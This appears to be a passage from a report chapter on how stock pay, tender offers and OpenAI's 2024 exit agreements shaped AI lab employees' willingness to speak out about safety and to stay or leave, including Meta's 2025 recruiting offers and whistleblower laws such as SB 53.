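The chapter uses the crisis to support a broader argument about who threatens an AI company's mission. It starts from a 2017 paper in which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" to describe how listed companies shed their social commitments.

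In their example, a bidder offers to buy a company and make it more profitable by making it "dirty", say by letting it pollute. Many shareholders would prefer a clean company. But each owns so few shares that their decision won't affect the outcome, so they feel little responsibility and accept the higher price. Directors who want to keep control expect this and adopt the dirty strategy themselves. If this is how drift happens, founders who care about a mission should take power away from shareholders and give it to a protected board.

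OpenAI had done that, but according to the chapter it had guarded against the wrong people. By paying its staff and Microsoft partly in equity, it created "superstakeholders", who want profit as shareholders do but are also indispensable. A company carries on as before when an unhappy shareholder sells, but it has very little left if all its researchers leave. Microsoft had similar power because it supplied the computers, and Altman had once said that losing access to its servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

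The chapter also argues that equity makes employees more willing to take risks, because it gives them a share of the gains. Employees paid only a salary may lose their jobs if a risk fails and gain little if it succeeds, so they tend to prefer stability.

This second claim is weaker than it looks. Suppose a rushed product launch is equally likely to triple a company's value or destroy it. An employee with $2 million of stock and $500,000 of other savings would end up with either $6.5 million or $500,000, an average gain of $1 million. But if every doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person, as assumed earlier, the employee should refuse the gamble, because it either multiplies their wealth by 2.6 or divides it by five. An outside investor with a small part of their fortune in the company would accept it.

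People whose wealth is mostly in one company's stock therefore have reasons to be careful with the company. Tender offers weaken those reasons. If the same employee had already moved $10 million out of the stock and kept $2 million in it, the gamble would leave them with at least $10 million and possibly $16 million, and under the same assumption they should now take it. Helping staff cash out may make them more independent, as the earlier sections suggested, but it may also make those who stay more willing to risk the company.

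OpenAI's history only partly supports the argument. Its founders decided to create a for-profit company in 2019, when the charity's employees did not yet have equity, so employee shareholders can't have caused that first move away from the charity. OpenAI made the move because it needed money, computers and recruits. At most, the wish to offer equity to future staff played a part.

The removal of profit caps in 2025 fits the argument better, since employees and investors both gained from it. However, OpenAI said it changed its structure because donations and investments with capped returns could not cover the enormous cost of building AGI. A lab with entirely selfless employees would also have had to cover that cost.

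The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to oppose OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. As a result, directors must put the mission above shareholders' interests when they decide on safety and security, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). This group of critics still thought the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, but considered it a substantial improvement on the original plan. The Harvard chapter had argued that society shouldn't rely on companies' own governance to control serious risks, and in this case public officials secured a protection that the company's first proposal lacked.

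Two other Harvard scholars, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, see nearly the opposite danger. In a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, they criticise OpenAI and Anthropic for letting "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much of the investors' profit to give up. They know of only one earlier case, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's under Unilever, where they say the guardians hurt investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. This single case is weak evidence about AI labs, but it is a reminder that a board without financial stakes can also make bad decisions.

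The disagreement is largely about whether firing Altman would have made AI safer. If so, employees with equity helped defeat a valuable safeguard, but if the board had misjudged the situation, they stopped it from wrecking the company without any benefit to safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said the aim was to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission. We never saw what the company would have done under another chief executive, so it is hard to call the revolt a case of drift with any confidence.

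One way the chapter considers to weaken the pull of equity is for a company to give staff more shares if it meets AI safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. Someone would have to define and measure those goals, though, and a board that had already drifted from the company's mission could make them easy to meet. Such grants also typically pay out after about three years, while some harms might take far longer to appear, and few recruits would accept shares that vest in 20 years.

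The other approach is to raise money to pay employees in cash. The company could sell bonds that it doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals, or low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The difficulty is finding enough buyers. OpenAI tried a simpler version in 2016, using donations instead of bonds, and within three years its founders had decided they couldn't raise enough that way.

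### Stock pay and share sales since 2023

OpenAI's stock pay in 2025 averaged $1.5 million for each of about 4,000 employees, or roughly $6 billion in total. The charity's entire 2016 payroll would have covered the stock pay of fewer than five average employees. The average 2025 grant was worth nearly four-fifths of the combined 2016 salary and bonus of Sutskever, then one of the most sought-after researchers in the world.

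OpenAI's share sales have grown along with its valuation.

| Date | Amount sold | Value of OpenAI | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | not public | $27–29 billion | outside investors |
| February 2024 | not public | $80 billion | Thrive Capital |
| Late 2024 | about $1.5 billion | $157 billion | SoftBank |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Thrive Capital, SoftBank and others |
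| August 2026 | about $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI |

Victor and Woo give the lower figure for early 2023 in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, and report that talks over the sale began the previous autumn.

Reports from the time resolve conflicting accounts of when the $6.6 billion sale took place. Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, described early talks in August 2025. Ghaffary, writing for Bloomberg, reported the completed sale on October 2, 2025, as did Reuters in The Star's *OpenAI hits US$500bil valuation after share sale to SoftBank, others, source says* (2025). The sale is easy to confuse with an October 2024 fundraising round, which was also worth $6.6 billion but brought in money for the company rather than for current and former employees.

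OpenAI had allowed employees to sell more than $10 billion of stock in 2025, but they sold no more than two-thirds of that amount. Ghaffary's source suggested this might show confidence in the business. Tax could also have discouraged some people from selling.

OpenAI funded the August purchase itself, with help from the $122 billion it raised in March 2026, according to 赵 in *OpenAI斥资70亿美元回购员工股份，估值8520亿美元静待上市窗口*. The price matched the valuation from the March round.

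The terms of these sales can encourage people to stay even after their equity has vested. Clark reported that the 2025 sale was open only to people with at least two years' service, so someone with 20 months at OpenAI had good reason not to leave yet. In the 2024 SoftBank sale, every eligible current employee could sell up to $10 million of stock, but former employees could count on selling only $2 million, according to Fortune (2024). Someone with enough vested stock who resigned just before that sale could have lost the chance, for the time being, to sell $8 million of it. That is more than 50 years of pay at the $150,000 charity salary in the earlier example. Former employees did keep their stock, though until May 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements had made even that uncertain.

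## Shares and speaking out: OpenAI's exit agreements and later staff protests

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. The terms became public on May 17, when *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) described an exit agreement that bound signers for life. OpenAI withdrew most of the terms within a week.

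OpenAI's exit agreements are the clearest public case of an AI company using equity to control what people said about it. Since then, other AI researchers have spoken out while holding shares or after giving them up, which weakens the claim that equity always keeps people quiet.

### What leavers had to sign

Employees who leave normally lose their unvested equity, but vested equity is pay for work they have already done. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take it back was "egregious and unusual."

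In the opening worked example, OpenAI's terms would also have put at risk the $2.5 million of stock the researcher had already earned.

The exit agreement had a non-disparagement clause, which is a promise not to criticise the company, and a nondisclosure clause that covered the agreement itself, so people who signed could not explain why they were silent. Companies commonly offer extra severance pay for such a promise, but OpenAI only let people keep the vested equity they already had.

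OpenAI's power over staff equity came from documents that few employees had reason to study. Under a separation letter, departing employees had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. The founding documents of the company that held the equity contained the same condition. They also let OpenAI reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed, and gave it complete discretion over who could sell in a tender offer.

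In practice, people had much less than 60 days, and most signed the exit documents. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. When one departing employee asked for another week to read them, an OpenAI representative refused. Another who wanted two more weeks was told that not signing could affect their equity.

One former employee refused to sign and went to a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its approach and told him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would still own his units, so OpenAI could truthfully say it had taken nothing, but he would have almost no way to turn them into money. Someone shut out in the spring of 2024 would have missed all three sales since then, and OpenAI has still not gone public.

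### What Daniel Kokotajlo gave up

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 without signing the exit agreement. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. In an online discussion started by simeon_c, he estimated that the equity he was giving up would have been at least 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by confidentiality terms from when he joined, but he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI later. He did not yet know what he would want to say, or whether the sacrifice was worth it.

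Someone who loses 85% of their wealth has almost seven times less than before. An early employee who had already sold $10 million of stock and gave up another $2 million would lose only a sixth of their wealth. If every doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person, as assumed earlier, Kokotajlo's sacrifice was about ten times as large as the early employee's. Threats to take away equity therefore work best on people who have not yet been able to sell much.

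simeon_c suggested that people who fund AI safety work should repay part of Kokotajlo's loss, so that others would be readier to refuse. Someone else in the discussion thought the money would do more good in court. A judge might well reject OpenAI's claim to vested equity, and one ruling would free every former employee at once, whereas compensating leavers one by one would let OpenAI keep what it had taken.

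Another participant asked whether Kokotajlo could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. Any lab employee who plans to donate their shares could face the same choice. The best reply was that Kokotajlo might later work in AI policy or lead a safety organisation, and that someone who has secretly promised not to criticise a leading AI company is badly placed to do either.

He probably kept his equity in the end. OpenAI told former employees on May 23 that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. He made his decision expecting to lose the money, so it shows the same thing about him either way.

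### What OpenAI said and withdrew

The day after the first Vox article, Altman wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop," and that OpenAI had never taken any back. He also said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had existed since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

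Documents that Vox published on May 22 make this hard to accept. Kwon had signed the separation letter containing the 60-day condition, and Altman had signed the holding company's founding documents in April 2023. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read every clause, but OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge.

Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he had known. Markov was not a neutral witness, since he worked at Anthropic by then and the declaration was part of a filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. But he made the accusation formally and under his own name.

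On May 23, in a memo seen by CNBC (2024), OpenAI promised former employees that it would not cancel their vested units or enforce the non-disparagement terms. The company also said it would remove those terms from its standard exit paperwork.

The release did not cover agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as "a majority" of past employees. Senior people are more likely to negotiate mutual terms, so the release may have left out some of those who knew most about the company, but OpenAI did not say how many.

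The memo also left the question of share sales open. In late May, one former employee wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would ever exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell their units back. He had received no answer when CNBC (2024) reported on his inquiry in June. OpenAI had told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, but that helps little if they can sell only a small part of their holding.

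Later in June, OpenAI said that current and former employees would take part in tender offers equally, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Fortune reported that earlier sales had penalised former employees who joined competitors. The new promise seems inconsistent with the SoftBank sale that December, which had a much lower limit for former staff. OpenAI had given up its power to cancel vested equity, but current employees could still expect better terms than former ones.

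### The safety staff who left in 2024

The exit agreements became public during a series of departures from OpenAI's safety teams. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, resigned in the same week in May. OpenAI had set up the team in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. After the two resigned, the company disbanded the team and moved some of its members to other groups.

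The most quoted figure for the departures is Kokotajlo's August 2024 estimate, reported by Fortune (2024), that nearly half of the staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. He made the estimate four months after leaving OpenAI himself, and it depends on who counts as working on long-term risks. Without a figure for turnover in OpenAI's other teams, it is hard to say how unusual the losses were.

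A count of named people is smaller but easier to check. *OpenAI*, by thezvi, lists seven safety researchers who left in the six months to mid-May 2024: Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov, William Saunders and Ryan Lowe. Not all of them resigned. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, for example, so the list isn't a count of people who left in protest.

Leike gave the most detailed reasons, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of its computing power, but the team received about 1% to 2%, according to a New Yorker investigation that Tech Brew summarised in 2026. Kokotajlo said he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders. Lawfare linked this to the directors' similar complaint about Altman when they fired him the previous November.

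None of these reasons concerns pay. OpenAI's terms also gave no one a financial reason to leave, since a person who wanted to criticise the company could keep their equity more safely by staying. Equity may still have affected when people left, because the February 2024 share sale had turned some people's units into cash, which would have made leaving easier. No one has said publicly that they waited for the sale.

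Some of those who left OpenAI joined or founded other companies where they could hold equity. Leike joined Anthropic and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, went to the Institute for Law & AI, an independent research organisation. These cases are too few to show how equity affected people's choices.

The public record of why people left OpenAI is also skewed. Before May 23, the exit agreement barred anyone who had signed it from saying they left because OpenAI was careless about safety. The reasons we have therefore come disproportionately from people who refused to sign or who spoke despite the risk.

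### "Right to Warn" and the law

On June 4, 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's memo, thirteen people published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Four still worked at OpenAI and signed anonymously, and two came from Google DeepMind, though The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* described all thirteen as former OpenAI employees. Kokotajlo signed under his own name. In an interview quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, he accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to be first to build AGI.

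The letter's signatories asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and independent experts, and for employees to be free to go public if that failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were too narrow because they mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried the signatories.

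California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, meets part of this demand. Since January 2026, companies that develop frontier models in the state may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger, or retaliate against those who do. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger is specific and substantial, but does not have to show that the company broke a law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

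The protection is narrow, though. It applies to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to rely on older laws. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but not reports to newspapers or the public. The law was written for employees, so someone who speaks out after leaving, as Kokotajlo did, may have less protection.

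SB 53 does not mention equity, but cancelling an employee's vested shares for reporting a danger would very probably count as retaliation. Retaliation would be harder to prove if the company instead gave that person a smaller stock grant the following year, since managers decide the size of grants and rarely have to explain their decisions.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, would go further. It would protect former employees and contractors as well as current staff, and no employment contract could waive its protections. Someone who suffered retaliation could seek their job back, twice their lost pay, and damages. OnLabor cites Kokotajlo as someone who spoke out even though OpenAI had made his equity conditional. Under the bill, a person in his position would probably have to claim the lost equity as damages, because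 it was neither a job nor unpaid wages.

Like SB 53, the federal bill mainly covers reports to officials and managers. Neither would cover a resignation letter posted online, though several of the best-known warnings have reached the public that way.

### Employees who signed open letters

In July 2026, AI company employees signed "Pacing the Frontier," a letter asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if this became necessary. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it a few days later. All the signatories worked at companies building frontier models, so most presumably held equity or the promise of it.

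This is weaker evidence against the judgement effect than it seems. A slowdown could cost these people a lot of money, but signing put almost none of them at odds with their employer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI endorsed the aim in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause as early as June 4, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

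The signatories also asked for something that need not hurt any one lab. If Anthropic slowed down alone, its rivals would overtake it and its shares would lose value, but if every lab slowed at once, none would fall behind and all might save money on computing. A shareholder could therefore support the letter and still resist a delay to their own company's next model. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) mentions senior executives among the signatories, and these executives must have understood this.

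Another letter from 2026 is a better test because it asked the signatories' own employers to turn down business. Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of their AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take its place.

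Even so, each signer probably took little financial risk. One military contract makes little difference to Alphabet's value, and one signature among the letter's thousand could not have much effect on the share price. Signing may have put their careers at more risk than their shares.

### Jacob Coxon and others who spoke alone

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, and employees had to stay for six before any of their stock vested. "I left before any of my equity vested," he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. By then, his resignation post, which warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, had more than 115 million views.

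Unlike Kokotajlo, Coxon gave up only unvested equity, and Anthropic did not threaten to take anything he had earned. His first shares would have vested in about November, the month the company listed. The size of his grant is not public. If it vested evenly over four years, the first instalment would have been an eighth of it. A $4 million grant, for example, would have given him $500,000 of stock for staying another two months.

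Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, his former employer. His case is more useful than a simple sacrifice would be because his warning covered the whole industry and could have reduced the value of those shares. The warning could also have helped OpenAI at Anthropic's expense, but that seems an unlikely motive, since Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that pressure to race would lead it to do so in future.

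Coxon's warning was also easier to believe because he left before his shares vested. Most researchers who had resigned over safety from other companies, Google in particular, had done so after years of work and presumably kept a good deal of vested stock. That does not make them less sincere, but a listener who knows nothing else about two people has more reason to trust the one who gave something up. Coxon later spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company went public (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*).

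The response from inside Anthropic may matter more than the resignation. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Hubinger had not resigned, and a senior employee would normally have held a lot of stock two months before a listing. His reply is hard to reconcile with the idea that equity stops people from saying alarming things about their employer.

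However, Anthropic tolerates this kind of alarm more than most companies would. Its listing prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," so an employee who says AI could be disastrous is close to the company's official position. Saying a particular model is unsafe to release next week would put more money at stake, and that kind of judgement matters most in risk assessment.

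Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months and wrote that the leading labs were overvalued, although he held about $700,000 of OpenAI stock that he could not sell until the company had listed and a lock-up period had ended. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that the stock was a "huge proportion" of his net worth. Under the twelve-month vesting cliff that OpenAI used until 2025, he would have left without any of this stock.

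Ho was talking about business prospects, not safety. He was also starting a company to sell training data for tasks that he said AI models still did badly, so he had an interest in people believing that. But his case shows that a large holding need not make someone optimistic about it. He suspected that most of his former colleagues tried not to "think too hard about these questions."

### Why the silent matter

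These cases show that some people with shares still recognise problems and speak out, so the judgement effect doesn't apply to everyone. Equity could still make people somewhat less likely to speak, and that weaker effect could be important.

Suppose 500 people at a lab privately believe that it is taking unacceptable risks. Without equity, 10% of them, or 50 people, would say so in public. If equity halves that rate, 25 people speak and another 25 keep quiet because of their shares. Outsiders see the 25 who speak and may conclude that equity keeps nobody quiet, because they can't tell the other 25 apart from the 450 who would have kept quiet anyway.

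People who speak out also differ from those who don't, and may have more savings, fewer dependants, stronger convictions or better prospects elsewhere. Coxon and Kokotajlo both gave up or risked equity because they cared a great deal about the danger, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a typical colleague would do. It would be fairer to compare similar people with different amounts of equity at stake, but outsiders can't do this because labs don't publish individual holdings.

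OpenAI's release of its former employees on May 23, 2024 allows a rough before-and-after comparison. If the threat to their equity had been keeping them quiet, more of them should have spoken out afterward, and five signed "Right to Warn" by name within two weeks. The timing fits, but the Vox articles had also brought public sympathy and press attention, which would have encouraged people to speak even if they had no shares. Two other former employees signed anonymously even though OpenAI had promised to leave their equity alone, perhaps because they did not trust the promise or feared something other than losing money.

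## Meta's 2025 offers and the response of its rivals

OpenAI's exit agreements had made it expensive for employees to leave. A year after OpenAI withdrew the agreements, Meta began offering researchers at OpenAI and other labs enormous sums to leave. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. He wanted to catch up with rivals after a lukewarm response to Meta's Llama 4 model, according to Fortune (2025).

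### What Meta offered

Meta spent its largest known sums on companies. It invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead the new unit. Zuckerberg also agreed to buy a venture capital firm founded by Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross before hiring both men, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. These deals do not show what any of the three men earned at Meta.

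The figures for individual recruits come from press reports, many of which cite unnamed sources. OODA Loop's *Here’s What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent* summarises a WIRED report of packages worth up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. WIRED counted at least ten very large offers to OpenAI staff. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, called such reports false and said others had "misrepresented" the company's pay. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that none of the recruits from OpenAI received an offer as high as $300 million.

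The best-known figure, a signing bonus of $100 million, is probably wrong. Sam Altman used it on a podcast in mid-June 2025 to describe Meta's offers to his staff. *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* (Bort and Temkin, 2025) reports that a researcher who had moved to Meta and executives at a leaked staff meeting both contradicted him within two weeks. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that some new hires had been offered $100 million in total pay, which is the closest Meta has come to confirming offers of this size. A signing bonus is usually paid at the start, but total pay may be spread over several years, and someone who leaves early may never receive most of it.

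| Person | Reported package | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoming Pang, from Apple | More than $200 million over several years | Depended on milestones |
| Matt Deitke | $250 million over four years | Whether $100 million in the first year was guaranteed |
| Andrew Tulloch, from Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $1.5 billion | He refused it, and Meta disputed the figure |
| Alexandr Wang, from Scale AI | $1 million salary, bonuses, and $100–150 million of equity over five years | Based on alleged leaks |

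Deitke was 24 and had worked at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. According to Oneindia, he turned down $125 million, and Zuckerberg then met him and doubled the offer, with $100 million guaranteed in the first year. The New York Times, as quoted in Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025), describes that first-year amount less firmly, as "potentially up to $100 million".

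The $1.5 billion figure reported for Tulloch is the least reliable measure of pay. It was based on the highest possible bonuses and very strong growth in Meta's share price, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). Gulf News' *Who is Andrew Tulloch?* reported that Stone called it "inaccurate and ridiculous." Mealha's article attributes its figures for Wang to alleged document leaks.

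### Vesting and performance conditions

A typical package combined a salary, a signing bonus and Meta stock, which was usually the largest part. Recruits who gave up a lot of start-up equity could get a bigger signing bonus, according to BestHub's *Why Meta Is Offering Over $200M to Top AI Engineers*.

Reports differ on how quickly the stock vested. WIRED's sources said the first year's stock vested immediately. Bloomberg described grants that typically depended on performance and could take longer than the usual four years to vest. Both could be true, because recruits negotiated separately and one contract could vest stock quickly at first and more slowly later.

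BestHub's example of a performance condition is stock that vests only if Meta's share price rises by a minimum percentage. If $150 million of a recruit's $200 million package depended on such a target, and the company had an even chance of reaching it, the package would be worth $125 million on average. A recruit who decided the target was out of reach would have at most $50 million to lose by leaving, so the published total can greatly overstate the financial incentive to stay.

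Share-price targets could also strengthen the judgement effect. A 1% fall in the share price takes $1.5 million off the value of $150 million of ordinary stock. But if the stock vests only above a certain price, and the price is just above that target on the day it is checked, the same fall could cost the whole $150 million.

Milestones tied to a researcher's own work could create an even more direct conflict. Pang's package depended on specific milestones, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple*. If a milestone required someone to finish a model by a set date, a delay for safety testing could cost that person money even if it left the share price unchanged.

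Large first-year payments make it easier to leave later. A recruit with $300 million spread evenly over four years gives up $75 million a year by leaving after the first. If $100 million arrives in the first year, the recruit gives up about $67 million a year and already has $100 million. But people who doubt that their skills will stay scarce have good reason to prefer money now to stock that vests in five years. Some researchers worry that AI will automate more of their work and weaken their bargaining position, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

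### Who moved and who refused

*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* counted at least 16 scientists and engineers who had moved to Meta from other AI companies. Ten came from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, one of ChatGPT's creators. Fortune (2025) reported that in a June 30 memo Zuckerberg had named 11 recruits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. More followed, and by September the core group, TBD Lab, had about 50 members, according to Fortune (2025).

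Most of the people Meta approached stayed where they were. Meta contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least ten, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gulf News. Many of the others may never have received an offer, so these figures don't show how many people turned down $100 million. But at least one senior researcher declined to become Meta's chief scientist.

Meta at first seemed unable to hire anyone from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Zuckerberg had reportedly offered to buy the company, which Meta denied, and then approached more than a dozen of its 50 employees. Murati told WIRED that nobody on the team had accepted an offer, according to Business Today (2025).

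Business Today mentions speculation that Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, stayed because of equity in the start-up. It valued the company at more than $30 billion, but Mealha reports a valuation of more than $5 billion shortly after launch. Business Today may have confused it with Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, which was worth about $32 billion. To match a $1 billion offer, Tulloch would have needed about a thirtieth of Thinking Machines at a $30 billion valuation, but a fifth at $5 billion.

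In October 2025 he left Thinking Machines for Meta, Reuters reported. A Thinking Machines spokesperson cited "personal reasons," and his pay at Meta was not disclosed. He had already worked at Meta for 11 years before 2023.

Altman said people stayed because of OpenAI's culture. He had an interest in saying so, and many of those who stayed also had a financial reason to, since OpenAI was preparing its October 2025 share sale. A researcher who turned down Meta that summer might have been loyal to OpenAI, waiting for the sale, or both.

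### How rivals responded

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, compared the losses to a burglary and told staff that executives were "recalibrating" pay. OpenAI paid its one-time bonuses in August 2025. Two accounts, both relying on the Wall Street Journal, differ on the largest bonuses. HR Grapevine says that some people received millions of dollars, while *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* puts the maximum at $1.5 million. OpenAI's average stock pay for 2025 was also $1.5 million, so someone may have mixed up the two figures.

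A bonus makes leaving more expensive only while some of it is unpaid or would have to be repaid. Someone who receives $2 million from OpenAI at once, with no duty to repay it, can leave the next day and keep all of it. If OpenAI instead paid the bonus in equal instalments over two years, someone who left after one year would give up $1 million. An immediate bonus may still persuade someone to stay by showing that the company values them or by removing a grievance about pay.

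Ending the vesting cliff lets employees who leave early keep some of their stock. The table shows how much an employee with a $4 million grant would keep, assuming a steady share price and monthly vesting over four years once any cliff has passed.

| Vesting terms | Leaves after 5 months | Leaves after 9 months | Leaves after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month cliff | nothing | nothing | $2 million |
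| 6-month cliff | nothing | $750,000 | $2 million |
| No cliff | $417,000 | $750,000 | $2 million |

The change helps OpenAI recruit but does not help it keep employees who have already passed the old cliff. Without a cliff, Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic after four months, would have kept about $333,000 of stock from the same grant and could still have issued his warning.

Meta's campaign can't explain all of this. OpenAI first shortened its vesting cliff in April 2025, two months before Zuckerberg set up the new unit (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says*, 2025). OpenAI's stock pay had also grown more than fivefold in 2024, to $4.4 billion. Its average grant in 2025 implies a total of roughly $6 billion, only about a third more. Competition was already making OpenAI's staff much richer, though Meta may have pushed up pay very quickly for a small group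 of people.

Other employers refused to bid as high. Apple declined to counter Meta's offer to Pang, and Anthropic would not match Meta's offers to its staff. xAI hired more than a dozen researchers and engineers from Meta. Its founder, Elon Musk, called Meta's offers "insane" and said xAI's equity had more room to grow. Unlisted companies can compete by offering equity without spending much cash, but existing shareholders bear the cost. HR Grapevine reports that some investors complained privately that large grants to staff were reducing their returns.

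### The recruits who soon left

Two of Meta's recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, went back to OpenAI after less than a month, according to a WIRED report cited by The Decoder (2025). Meta confirmed Knight's departure but told Fortune that Verma had never started work in the core TBD Lab.

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI unit but spared TBD Lab, where many of the highly paid recruits worked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). The recruits who left TBD Lab therefore gave up jobs that Meta was protecting.

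Pang's departure is better evidence about retention because so much money was involved. He moved to OpenAI after about seven months at Meta, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*. OpenAI had pursued him for several months, and he had reportedly told colleagues he was happy at Meta. If his $200 million had vested evenly over four years, he would have forfeited about $171 million. His actual loss may have been much smaller if he doubted he would reach his milestones, or if OpenAI compensated him.

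Tulloch announced in September 2026 that he was leaving, about 11 months after joining. According to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026), he had waited until Meta launched Muse, a new family of models and an assistant. A payment linked to the launch could explain the delay, but he may just have wanted to finish the work with his colleagues.

The start-ups that had resisted Meta also lost people. Within about a year, four of Thinking Machines' co-founders had left: Tulloch, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Lilian Weng. Metz had moved from OpenAI to Thinking Machines in 2024 and returned to OpenAI in early 2026. Metz then joined Meta in August 2026, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). Zoph left OpenAI for Google that month.

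Weng said being a co-founder was damaging her health and she wanted a more focused job. The Information then reported that she was rejoining OpenAI. Founders often hold large stakes, so these exits suggest that equity in a promising start-up isn't enough to keep everyone either. Daniel Gross, the chief executive of Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, had left for Meta in 2025.

Axios concluded that AI companies can buy researchers' time but find it much harder to secure their lasting allegiance. The departures support this for a few famous people, but they cannot show that retention pay fails in general. If large unvested grants cut a 50-person lab's annual departures from ten to five, the press would probably cover those five departures widely but not report on the five people who stayed because of the grants.

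Knight, Verma and Pang all went to OpenAI, which could offer money, computing power and a chance to shape an important model. Top researchers told Axios that they care about the last two. These moves don't show whether unvested stock stops people from joining charities, because there is no sign that any of the three was considering one.

### Did any of the money go to safety research?

Most of the recruits named in 2025 built models. Jiahui Yu had led OpenAI's perception team, according to Fortune (2025). Jack Rae had worked on pretraining at Google, and Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI. Gross had run a company founded to build safe superintelligence, but Meta put him in charge of AI products.

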